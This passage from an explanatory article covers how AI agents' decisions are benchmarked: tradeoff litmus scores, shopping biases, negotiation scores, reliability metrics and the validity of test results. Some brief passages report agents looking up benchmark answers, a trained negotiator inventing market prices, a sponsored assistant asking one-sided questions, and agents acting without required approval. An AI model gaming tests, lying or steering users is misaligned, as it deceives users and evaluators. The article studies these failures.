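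The competency score uses prompts that state the user's interest rate, so every question has a right answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored 1.00. But when the prompt stated no rate, GPT-5 acted as if its rate were 4.9%, and Gemini as if its rate were 11.3%. At those rates, $100 now is equivalent to about $105 in a year for GPT-5 and about $112 for Gemini.

### Revenue against equal pay

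Another litmus test is a larger version of the problem with Ana and Ben. It has four workers, who bring in 1, 7, 13 and 19 per unit of task size, and 30 rounds with four tasks each. The prompt instructs the agent to maximise revenue and minimise differences in total pay, but doesn't specify how to weigh these goals. The agent has to use the results of earlier rounds to learn how productive each worker is.

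The researchers generate the tasks so that they can be split equally, with each worker getting tasks of total size 1,800. This split produces revenue of 1,800 × (1 + 7 + 13 + 19) = 72,000, which is roughly 30% below the maximum. The maximum is therefore about 103,000.

Each schedule is a point *P* with two coordinates, revenue and pay gap, where the pay gap is the difference between the best- and worst-paid workers. The litmus score shows how far this point lies along the line from the most equal schedule to the one with the highest revenue:

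$$S = \frac{\langle P - P_{\text{equal}},\; P_{\text{revenue}} - P_{\text{equal}}\rangle}{\lVert P_{\text{revenue}} - P_{\text{equal}}\rVert^2}$$

The researchers cut off scores below 0 and above 1. A score near 0 indicates a preference for equal pay, and a score near 1 indicates a preference for revenue.

As written, this formula depends almost entirely on revenue. The two ends of the line differ by about 31,000 in revenue, while the pay gap cannot exceed the workers' total pay of 7,200. Eliminating the pay gap without changing revenue would therefore move the score by at most about 0.05. An agent that assigned tasks at random would earn about 72,000 on average, so its litmus score would be close to 0, as if it were pursuing only equal pay. By a rough calculation, its reliability would be about 0.9.

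The competency score guards against this mistake. In separate runs, the agent pursues only revenue or only equal pay, and the researchers average the two results:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{revenue}}{\text{highest possible revenue}} + \left(1 - \frac{\text{pay gap}}{\text{highest possible pay gap}}\right)\right]$$

Random assignment would reach about 70% of the highest possible revenue. Fish and colleagues also checked how close each model came to the best available combinations of revenue and equality when it pursued both goals at once. The results agreed closely with the competency scores.

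Reliability in this test is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores over 18 sets of tasks. Since litmus scores lie between 0 and 1, reliability can barely fall below 0.5, so 0.65 is worse than it seems. The table shows five of the sixteen models, the newest of which date from November 2025.

| Model | Litmus | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
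| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 0.33 may reflect poor scheduling rather than a compromise, because the model did badly at each goal separately. Claude 4.1 Opus was competent, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a manager could not tell in advance which goal it would favour.

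Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only competent model to favour revenue. A manager who let the model weigh the goals would give up about 9% of the possible revenue with Gemini and about 30% with Claude 4.5 Opus. Neither result counts as an error unless the manager has stated λ.

There is some evidence that the leaning extends beyond this task. Fish and colleagues compared litmus scores with a survey in which Americans judged the political slant of models' answers. Respondents saw a stronger slant toward the Democratic Party in models from companies whose models leaned more toward equal pay. The comparison covers only four companies, and the researchers recommend using litmus scores mainly to rank models.

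### Does the wording change the tradeoff?

A litmus score would be of little use if trivial changes to the prompt altered it, so Fish and colleagues repeated the patience test with 36 prompts that differed only in the user's name. They used six models and a single delay, which their paper gives as one month when describing the design and one year in the results. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in implied interest rates, while the name explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant.

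This is good evidence that names matter little, but the percentages depend on how much the models differ. In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 11.3%, while the other five models ranged from 3.8% to 6.8%. With such a wide spread, the effect of names would look small as a share of the total even if it mattered to individual users. Gemini was also the only model whose rate differed by the gender the name suggested. The researchers ran this check only on the patience test, so it doesn't show whether the leaning toward equal pay would persist if, for example, the two goals were listed in the opposite order.

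Economists also test consistency with a method called revealed preference, which needs no stated objective. Suppose an agent has $10 a week to spend on coffee and tea for a household.

| Week | Coffee price | Tea price | Agent buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | $8 |

Each week, the agent could have bought the other week's basket and had $2 left to spend. Its week 1 choice implies that the basket with more coffee is better, but its week 2 choice implies the opposite. If the household's tastes stayed the same and it always prefers more of either drink, no objective fits both choices. According to Fish and colleagues, earlier studies tested language models with a general version of this rule, or measured how far a model's choices depart from the best-fitting objective.

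An agent can pass a consistency test without serving the user, for example by always buying tea for someone who dislikes it.

### Right answers and attitudes in DTBench

Sometimes people agree on the facts and on what every outcome is worth but still disagree about the best choice. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

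Evidential decision theory treats the player's choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. It gives an expected value of $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause, and since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, taking both always adds $1,000. The usual formula for expected value avoids this dispute by assuming that the choice does not change how likely each state of the world is.

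*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), which contains 537 multiple-choice questions about problems of this kind. Of these, 407 test capability and have right answers, which a second expert checked. The other 130 ask about attitudes. For example, a capability question might ask for the expected payoff of taking both boxes, which can be calculated as $11,000, while an attitude question might ask whether to take both, which depends on which decision theory is right.

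According to Epoch AI, which publishes the results, random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, so this part of the benchmark hardly distinguishes the best models any more. The attitude questions don't count toward the score. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) instead labels each answer by whether it agrees with evidential theory, causal theory, both or neither, and reports how often the model agreed with each.

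The decision theory plays the same role here as λ does in the scheduling problem. An evaluator who adopted causal decision theory could grade the attitude questions on which that theory gives a clear recommendation, but the grades would depend on the choice of theory.

### Changes that should not affect the choice

An evaluator can also present the same options twice, changing only a detail that should not matter. If the agent's choice shifts systematically with that detail, something other than the user's interests is influencing it. The evaluator can detect this without knowing the best choice, but it is difficult to find details that really are irrelevant.

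*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, software that edits web pages before an agent sees them. The agent opens the pages of two similar products and puts one in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten short messages, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" They added each message to one product, to the other, or to neither. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made the same kinds of choice.

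The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the agent would choose a product, before the researchers equalised ratings or prices.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o4 Mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
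| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers". GPT-4.1 Nano's behavior supports this, since it took the first product it viewed almost regardless of price or rating. The effect of price is less convincing evidence of bias. When the two products had the same rating, Llama 4 Maverick was 93.2 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper one, but most users would want the cheaper of two similar products.

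The average effect of all ten nudges isn't a measure of error, because some of them can be good reasons to change a choice. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" makes a purchase more attractive, and so does being able to return it, which a final sale rules out. A recommendation from Wirecutter, a product review site, had the largest effect on average and would be useful evidence if true, but a claim that the product is available only for the next hour is little evidence of its quality.

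The small effects found in people don't provide a standard for judging models either. If some shoppers strongly prefer the cheaper product and others take a high price as a sign of quality, their choices partly cancel out in the average. Repeated choices by a single model don't combine the preferences of different shoppers in this way.

How the agents combined price and rating is better evidence of a problem. Small differences in price or rating were often enough to decide the choice, and larger ones added little. An agent that weighed price against rating would respond more to a large difference than to a small one. Statements about the user had a similar effect. For example, if the prompt said that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the choice and ratings lost most of their influence. A tight budget justifies giving price more weight, but few users would accept a much worse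 product to save ten cents.

### Position on the page

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes the ACES experiments, in which three models chose one product for "a typical person" from pages showing eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly assigned positions and badges, and randomly varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They used 500 such pages for each of eight product categories.

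The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score, in which price enters as β_price × ln(price), and products with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. If a feature adds β to the score, the seller can multiply the price by

$$e^{\,\beta/|\beta_{\text{price}}|}$$

before the product loses its advantage. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 and β_price is −1.623, so the factor is about 2.13. A $50 lamp in the top row is then as attractive to the model as the same lamp at about $23.50 in the bottom row. The table gives the price increase that would cancel each advantage.

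| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 35% | 67% | 28% |

The largest figures may be extrapolations, because the researchers kept price changes small enough to leave the products broadly comparable. But the figures show that position affects choices even when one product is better than another.

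GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the third and fourth. A single ranking cannot justify all three preferences, although an agent that did not know the order was random could reasonably have given some weight to a high position, since real shops may rank products by popularity or relevance. The effect largely persisted when the prompt told the agent to ignore position. It also appeared in plain text lists, so the page layout was not the only cause. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

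Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a known best choice, in which one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones. When the discount was 1%, GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper listing in more than 25% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 63%. These choices are definitely errors, but each costs the user only about 1% of the price. The position effects could cost the user much more, but the loss can't be calculated without a known best choice.

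### What a seller's sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured influence in money directly. They presented two products with the same price, rating and specifications and added a sentence, or cue, to the description of one. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue at a price premium of *g*, the cue's price-equivalent is

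$$PE = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

This is the smallest premium at which the product loses its advantage. The researchers used each product order equally often, and each product carried the cue equally often. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models, all now well behind the leading models. The table shows results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
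|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it, against 1 in 10 returns it | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the best-seller claim and the neutral fact seem equally powerful, because even a weak preference is usually enough to decide between otherwise equal products. Raising the price shows that the best-seller claim is worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while the neutral fact is worth less than $3. ABxLab's percentages can also make weak and strong preferences look alike, especially in trials with matched ratings and prices.

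A weak cue can have a high price-equivalent if price has little effect on the model's choices. When two products were identical except for price and there was no cue, GPT-4o almost never chose the one that cost 10% more, but Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. The researchers therefore advise against ranking models by price-equivalents alone. Nova Micro's choices of the more expensive product were also clear mistakes, because it could have had the same product for less.

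### When a changed choice is a mistake

Buecheler and colleagues state that a price-equivalent does not by itself show an irrational bias. To find out whether the agent erred, an evaluator also has to know what the cue is worth as evidence. Suppose that one of two pairs of headphones is better, and that the better pair is worth *v* dollars more to the user. If the cue means that its product is the better one with probability *q*, the user should pay a premium of at most

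$$qv - (1-q)v = (2q-1)v$$

With *v* = $50 and *q* = 0.6, the premium should be no more than $10, so an agent that pays $17 extra for a best-seller claim overpays by $7. With *q* = 0.7, the limit is $20, so the same purchase is sensible. If a position is assigned at random, *q* is 0.5 and any premium is a loss.

A customer rating usually falls between these cases. It can be evidence of quality, but Cherep and colleagues cite research that found ratings often track objective quality poorly. An agent can therefore be right to prefer the higher-rated product and still give the rating too much weight. None of these experiments measured *q*, so they don't show how much of the agents' response to ratings was excessive.

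Some of the responses look like sensible use of evidence. In the study by Buecheler and colleagues, a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while one from experts in the right field was worth 21.6%. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave models papers or products with the same content and changed only the named source. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% for computer vision papers.

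The clearest errors occur when a model's choice changes with the wording, even though the information is the same. Khan and colleagues found that models treated a source's age differently when the prompt gave its founding year instead. Similarly, GPT-4o paid a 22.3% premium when told that nine in ten buyers keep the product, even though the other description gave the same return rate. Llama-3.3-70B paid no premium, so not all models make this mistake.

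### A question that hides the best option

A researcher who invents the user and fixes their preferences in advance can calculate the harm from an influence. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, did this for a shopping assistant that asks the user one question before another model recommends a product. The recommending model receives no information about sponsorship, so any commercial influence has to come through the question.

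Each simulated user has fixed weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for three product features, scored from 0 to 10. The value of a product within the budget is

$$\text{value} = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3}{10} - \frac{\text{price} - \text{lowest price}}{400}$$

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the product's scores and the lowest price is that of the cheapest product on offer. The last term is the exchange rate between quality and money that the litmus tests leave out. In Li's example, headphones A cost $103 and score 9, 4 and 6, while B cost $114 and score 4, 10 and 6. The sponsor sells B.

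The assistant asks whether wearing comfort or battery life matters more. B is far more comfortable than A, and their battery life is equal. The question leaves out the feature on which A is better. Two users with opposite needs both answer "wearing comfort", so a fixed recommendation rule recommends B to both.

| Weights for omitted feature, comfort, battery | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
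| 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| 0.22, 0.68, 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

For the first user, the recommendation is 0.235 worse than the best option, while for the second it is the best option. An auditor who saw only the products, the question, the answer and the recommendation could not tell the two users apart.

In the main experiment, GPT-6 Sol asked the questions in 40 cases under each of three instructions. With a neutral instruction, the recommending model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The rate was also 40% when the instruction mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale but told GPT-6 Sol to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the instruction explicitly told GPT-6 Sol to ask about the sponsor's advantage and leave out the rival's. This reduced average value by 0.0547. Twelve users were worse off, losing about 0.18 each on average, and none were better off.

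The study shows that a one-sided question can do harm, but not that assistants ask such questions without being instructed to. The users' weights are invented and all the products follow the same simple pattern, so the size of the loss is not evidence of how much real customers would lose. A language model judged 20 of the recommendations and rated all of them consistent with the visible answers, although five had a regret above 0.05. But it marked all 20 conversations as failing to cover the tradeoff.

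Li also tested whether a partial answer is enough to limit the user's loss. The method computes the largest regret each product could have under any weights that fit the answer. In the example, after the user answers "wearing comfort", B could still have a regret of about 0.53, because the user might care only about the omitted feature. If the assistant had asked about that feature and comfort instead, either answer would have identified a product with a regret below 0.03.

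With a limit of 0.05, this method could approve a recommendation in 34 of the 40 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 after a one-sided one. When it could not approve one, the assistant asked an extra neutral question. Average regret then fell to 0.0008, the same as if the assistant had asked the neutral question at the start.

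## Telling a reliable agent from a lucky one

Most of the scores so far are averages over many tasks or runs, and an average doesn't show how an agent's losses are spread. An agent that loses 5% of the possible value on every decision has the same average loss as one that makes the best choice in 95 of 100 decisions and loses all of it in the other five.

| | Loses 5% every time | Loses everything in 5 of 100 decisions |
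|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 5% | 5% |
| Exact optima | 0% | 95% |
| Largest single loss | 5% | 100% |

The two agents have the same average regret, and the one with the large losses looks far better when judged by how often it picks the best option. A company that places thousands of small orders would lose about the same with either. Someone buying a house would face a much greater risk with the agent that can lose everything. Average regret would reflect this difference if the objective counted one ruinous loss as worse than 20 small losses that add up to the same amount. But many benchmarks measure value in money, so a lost dollar counts the same whether or not the user can afford to lose it.

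A reliable agent does about equally well each time it repeats a task, still does so after small changes that shouldn't matter, and avoids severe mistakes. The litmus tests' reliability score was narrower, measuring only whether an agent made the same tradeoff each time.

### Repeating the task

An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell whether the agent would succeed again. The table compares two agents that each solve about 60 of 100 tasks in a typical run.

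| Agent | One run | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same 60 tasks every time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all *k* runs. Someone who can check five attempts and keep one that works would be better off with the agent that has a 60% chance on every task. When an agent acts without supervision, nobody discards its failed attempts, and users of the consistent agent can at least learn which tasks not to give it.

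Rare failures take many more runs to find. An agent that loses everything in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of completing five runs without doing so. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95 and the task needs 20 correct steps, the chance of success is

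$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

This assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Suppose the agent misunderstands the objective in 5% of runs, gets every step wrong in those runs, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step still has a success rate of 95%, but so does the whole task. If every run of a 20-step task contains exactly one mistake, at a random step, each step again has a success rate of 95%, but no run is free of mistakes. The evaluator therefore has to measure success on complete runs. The calculation also assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, although an agent may notice and correct it.

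### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power don't rely on average performance to judge whether a system is safe to use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies their approach to AI agents and defines twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same mix of actions, follow the same order and cost the same |
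| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

For consistency of results, the researchers run each of *T* tasks several times. If *p*ₜ is the share of successful runs on task *t*, the score is

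$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task adds the most to this score if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and nothing if it succeeds half the time. The agent that solves the same 60 tasks every time scores 1. The agent with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over a very large number of runs. With only five runs per task, it would score about 0.23 on average, because the success rate in five runs is often further from 50% than the true probability. Scores from a few runs make inconsistent agents look somewhat better than they are.

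Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two existing benchmarks. From GAIA, they took 165 tasks that involve things like searching the web and working with files. From τ-bench, they used simulated customer service tasks for an airline. They ran every task five times, had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was.

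Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others. They tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

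Most models handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded. In recent models, stated confidence came closer to actual success rates, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that always reports 80% confidence and succeeds on 80% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

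Some of these metrics are averages that can hide the problems they are meant to detect. For example, the score for rewording is the agent's accuracy with the new wording divided by its accuracy with the original, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60 tasks with each wording scores 1, even if it solves only 30 tasks with both.

The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare disasters. But their combined safety score is also an average:

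$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

The score gives severe violations a weight of 1 and minor ones 0.25. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Only the separate figures for frequency and severity distinguish the two agents. In the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

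Errors in the answer key can make an agent look unreliable too. Earlier work had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. Predictability was noticeably worse on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Repeated runs show how often an agent does well, but sometimes an evaluator has to judge a single decision after seeing its outcome. People tend to give the outcome too much weight. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to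 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the doctor's decision to operate an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

The doctor and the students knew the same facts in both versions. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, operating gives the man an expected 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. A doctor who wanted to maximize the man's expected lifespan should operate, and the man's death does not change that.

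Across the matched cases, the students' ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating, so the effect may be larger when people see only one version. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 online participants and again found the bias.

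Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. In a benchmark with known probabilities, the evaluator already has that information, so the outcome of a single decision adds no evidence about whether that decision was good.

Outcomes are more informative when there are many of them. In the stock example, where ordering 100 units is the better choice, an agent that orders 200 has a 20% chance of being ahead after one order, about 6% after five, and about 1% after 20.

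If there are only a few outcomes, an evaluator can also use a process measure, which scores how the agent reached its decision separately from the result. *STOCKTAKE* does this by comparing the problems an agent names with the orders it places. Reading the record of a run can reveal behaviour that a success score misses. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the records from four of them. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and some booked flights with the wrong credit card.

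### Scoring a negotiation and its result

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) combines an outcome score with a process score. An agent negotiates for a user in one of two settings, always against Gemini 3 Flash, which makes the first proposal. The negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

In the calendar setting, the agent arranges a meeting. It receives a value function, which rates each time slot's value to the user from 0 to 1. The other side's values are the reverse, so the best slot for one is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the first slot the other side requests always conflicts with the user's calendar.

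In the marketplace setting, the agent buys a product for a user. The user has a secret maximum price *p*ᵦ, and the seller has a lower secret minimum *p*ₛ. Both sides could accept any price between these limits, a range called the zone of possible agreement. The seller always opens above the user's maximum.

The outcome score, called outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent secures for the user. In the marketplace, for a price *p*, it is

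$$O = \frac{p_b - p}{p_b - p_s}$$

Suppose the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60. A deal at $70 scores 0.75 and a deal at $98 scores 0.05, but both would count as successes on a test of task completion.

The process score, called due diligence, is the share of the agent's actions that match what a fixed "reasonable-agent" policy would have done at the same point. The policy gathers information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only after trying better options. Microsoft sorts every task into one of four classes by whether each of the two scores is above or below 0.5.

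| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 0.5 or more** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

The four models tested were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than the current leading models. They completed nearly every task but often got poor results for the user. In the marketplace, every model's average outcome score was at or near zero, so sellers kept almost all of the available value. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they mostly followed the reasonable policy and still got a bad price.

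The results were better in the calendar setting, where each model was robust in more than half of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90%. Microsoft also reports that the average outcome there was below the midpoint of 0.5. A model that scores at least 0.5 in 90% of tasks must average at least 0.45. So if both statements describe Gemini under the same conditions, most of its good outcomes were at or just above 0.5.

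Better instructions helped some models. With a prompt to consult all available sources and push for the best outcome, GPT-5.4's outcome score rose by 0.21 in the calendar setting and 0.12 in the marketplace. In the example with prices between $60 and $100, 0.12 is worth $4.80. GPT-4.1 barely improved. Part of GPT-5.4's earlier shortfall may therefore have come from unclear instructions about how hard to bargain, but this doesn't explain the shortfall that remained.

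### What these scores compare the agent with

The due diligence score measures agreement with one handwritten policy. An agent that negotiates in a different but equally good way gets a low score, and if it also gets a good deal, the benchmark labels it lucky. Repeating the negotiation with different sellers would be a better test of luck, because a lucky agent should not keep getting good deals.

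Microsoft itself raises a similar objection when describing ThinkingBox, another of its evaluation tools. It argues that scoring the order in which an agent uses its tools "measures conformity to one reference trajectory", and ThinkingBox usually checks the final records instead. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) describes a benchmark that doesn't reward asking questions, because the agent may already know the decisive fact or the other person may volunteer it.

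Due diligence is also an average over steps, so it can hide one disastrous step just as average regret hides one disastrous decision. An agent that reveals the user's maximum price in the first of ten choices and follows the policy in the other nine scores 0.9.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much value an agent can lose through such a step. The benchmark's other negotiator is a script written to exploit any information it receives. A careful rule-based agent secured 70% of the attainable value. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit and changed nothing else, the agent secured none. The script is deliberately harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. Still, a single mistake like this one could have caused some of the "ineffective" negotiations in Microsoft's marketplace.

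It is also unclear what does the scoring. Microsoft's blog post describes the reasonable policy as deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. But Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, a guide to the software, states that a language model judges every task. The judge is the agents' default model unless the evaluator chooses another. Evaluators who compare several models should use one judge for all of them, because otherwise each model may grade itself.

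A perfect outcome score, like the hindsight optimum, may be out of reach for even the best negotiator, because it requires the seller to accept its minimum price, which the buyer doesn't know. If the seller refuses to go below $80 whatever the buyer does, no buyer in the example can score above 0.5, and even the best one can only just avoid the label "ineffective".

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same outcome score in an adapted version of the marketplace and found an average of 0.804 for GPT-4.1 and 0.985 for GPT-5.5. In the example, a buyer with GPT-4.1's average would pay about $68, whereas one with a score near zero would pay almost $100. The final evaluations used three opponents instead of one, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The newer results still show that a buyer can secure most of the value from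 some sellers, and that GPT-4.1 doesn't score near zero in every setup.

Microsoft could learn more about its own marketplace by having the reasonable policy negotiate with the same seller. If the policy also scored near zero, the "ineffective" agents would have done about as well as the benchmark's own standard. Liu avoids this problem by measuring value against the best deal an agent could reach without breaking its duties to the user, which is possible because a script fixes how the other side responds. Refusing to make any concessions also fails in Liu's benchmark. When an agent did this, the other side walked away in 97% of scenarios.

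Hua and colleagues also show that outcomes can improve for both good and bad reasons. They trained a small model to negotiate, rewarding it only for the final deal. Its marketplace score rose from 0.174 to 0.838. Before training, it revealed the user's maximum price or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and afterwards it almost never did. Its average opening offer fell from 96% of the maximum to 36%. But in a similar bargaining game, the trained model sometimes invented market prices to support its offers. Judged only by outcomes, this would count as good negotiating, although many users wouldn't want an agent to lie for them.

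A process measure can check for specific violations without prescribing how to negotiate. Liu's benchmark records whether the agent accepts a deal worse than the user's limit, acts without a required approval, or reveals confidential information. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without any such violation. The 17 open-weight models Liu tested succeeded in 6% to 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for the careful rule-based agent, which Liu wrote knowing how the scenarios were made. Ranking the models by how often they reached a deal gave much the same order as ranking them by this stricter measure. But 48% of their deals involved at least one violation, so reaching a deal is little assurance that an agent has served the user properly.

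## Why results may not carry over to real tasks

A company that reads that an agent found the best option in 90% of test tasks may want to let it choose suppliers. The company then relies on five assumptions:

1. The test includes every option that matters.
2. Its objective is what the user wants.
3. Its probabilities are correct.
4. The world does not react to the choice in ways the test leaves out.
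5. The agent behaves in use as it does in the test.

Researchers discuss such assumptions in terms of validity. Construct validity is whether a score measures the intended ability. *AlgoWorlds*, for example, may measure unaided search more than judgement. External validity is whether a result also holds for other tasks, users and settings. An agent that weighs costs well in a simulated shop may still make poor purchasing decisions for a hospital.

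### How each assumption can fail

Suppose a hospital can buy gloves for $9.00 a box from one supplier or $10.00 from another. In a test with these two options, an agent that picks the first has zero regret. But a good buyer might offer the second supplier a two-year contract and get a price of $8.50, which is 50 cents a box less than the test's optimal choice.

A test's objective can be wrong for a particular person. In Baron and Hershey's medical case, an operation raises a 55-year-old man's life expectancy from 10 more years to 13.8, but 8% of patients die from it. Suppose the man mainly wants to live until his youngest child has grown up, ten years from now. If the life expectancies were exact, he would be certain to live that long without the operation and would have a 92% chance with it. A test that scored expected lifespan would count refusing the operation as a mistake with a regret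 of 3.8 years.

A laboratory planning its research rarely has a figure as solid as that 8%. For example, a laboratory that can afford to study only one of three untried battery materials has no record of how often such materials work. A test that stated each material's probability of working would remove the hardest part of the decision. But a wrong probability matters only if it changes the choice. The operation gives the longer expected lifespan if fewer than a third of patients die from it, so a doctor who didn't know whether the true figure was 5% or 16% could still recommend it on those grounds.

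Other people may also react to a choice. A manufacturer that buys a part from two suppliers could save $1 a unit by moving all its orders to the cheaper one. If the other supplier then closes its production line, the remaining one may charge $3 more next year. In *STOCKTAKE*, where orders cannot affect suppliers, ports or freight rates, an agent can do well without considering such reactions.

Finally, the agent may behave differently in use. An agent that plans research may do well in a test because it remembers the published study on which the task is based. It cannot do this when a laboratory uses it to plan a new study.

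A test's assumptions don't have to hold exactly. According to *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs*, the philosopher James Joyce argued that people who simplify a decision also commit themselves to the view that their preferences would stay the same if they considered more options and uncertainties. Users can check whether the best choice in a test would stay the same too. The glove test fails this check because considering another option changes the best choice. The doubt about the operation's death rate is harmless, since the best choice is the same despite it.

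### Small and large worlds

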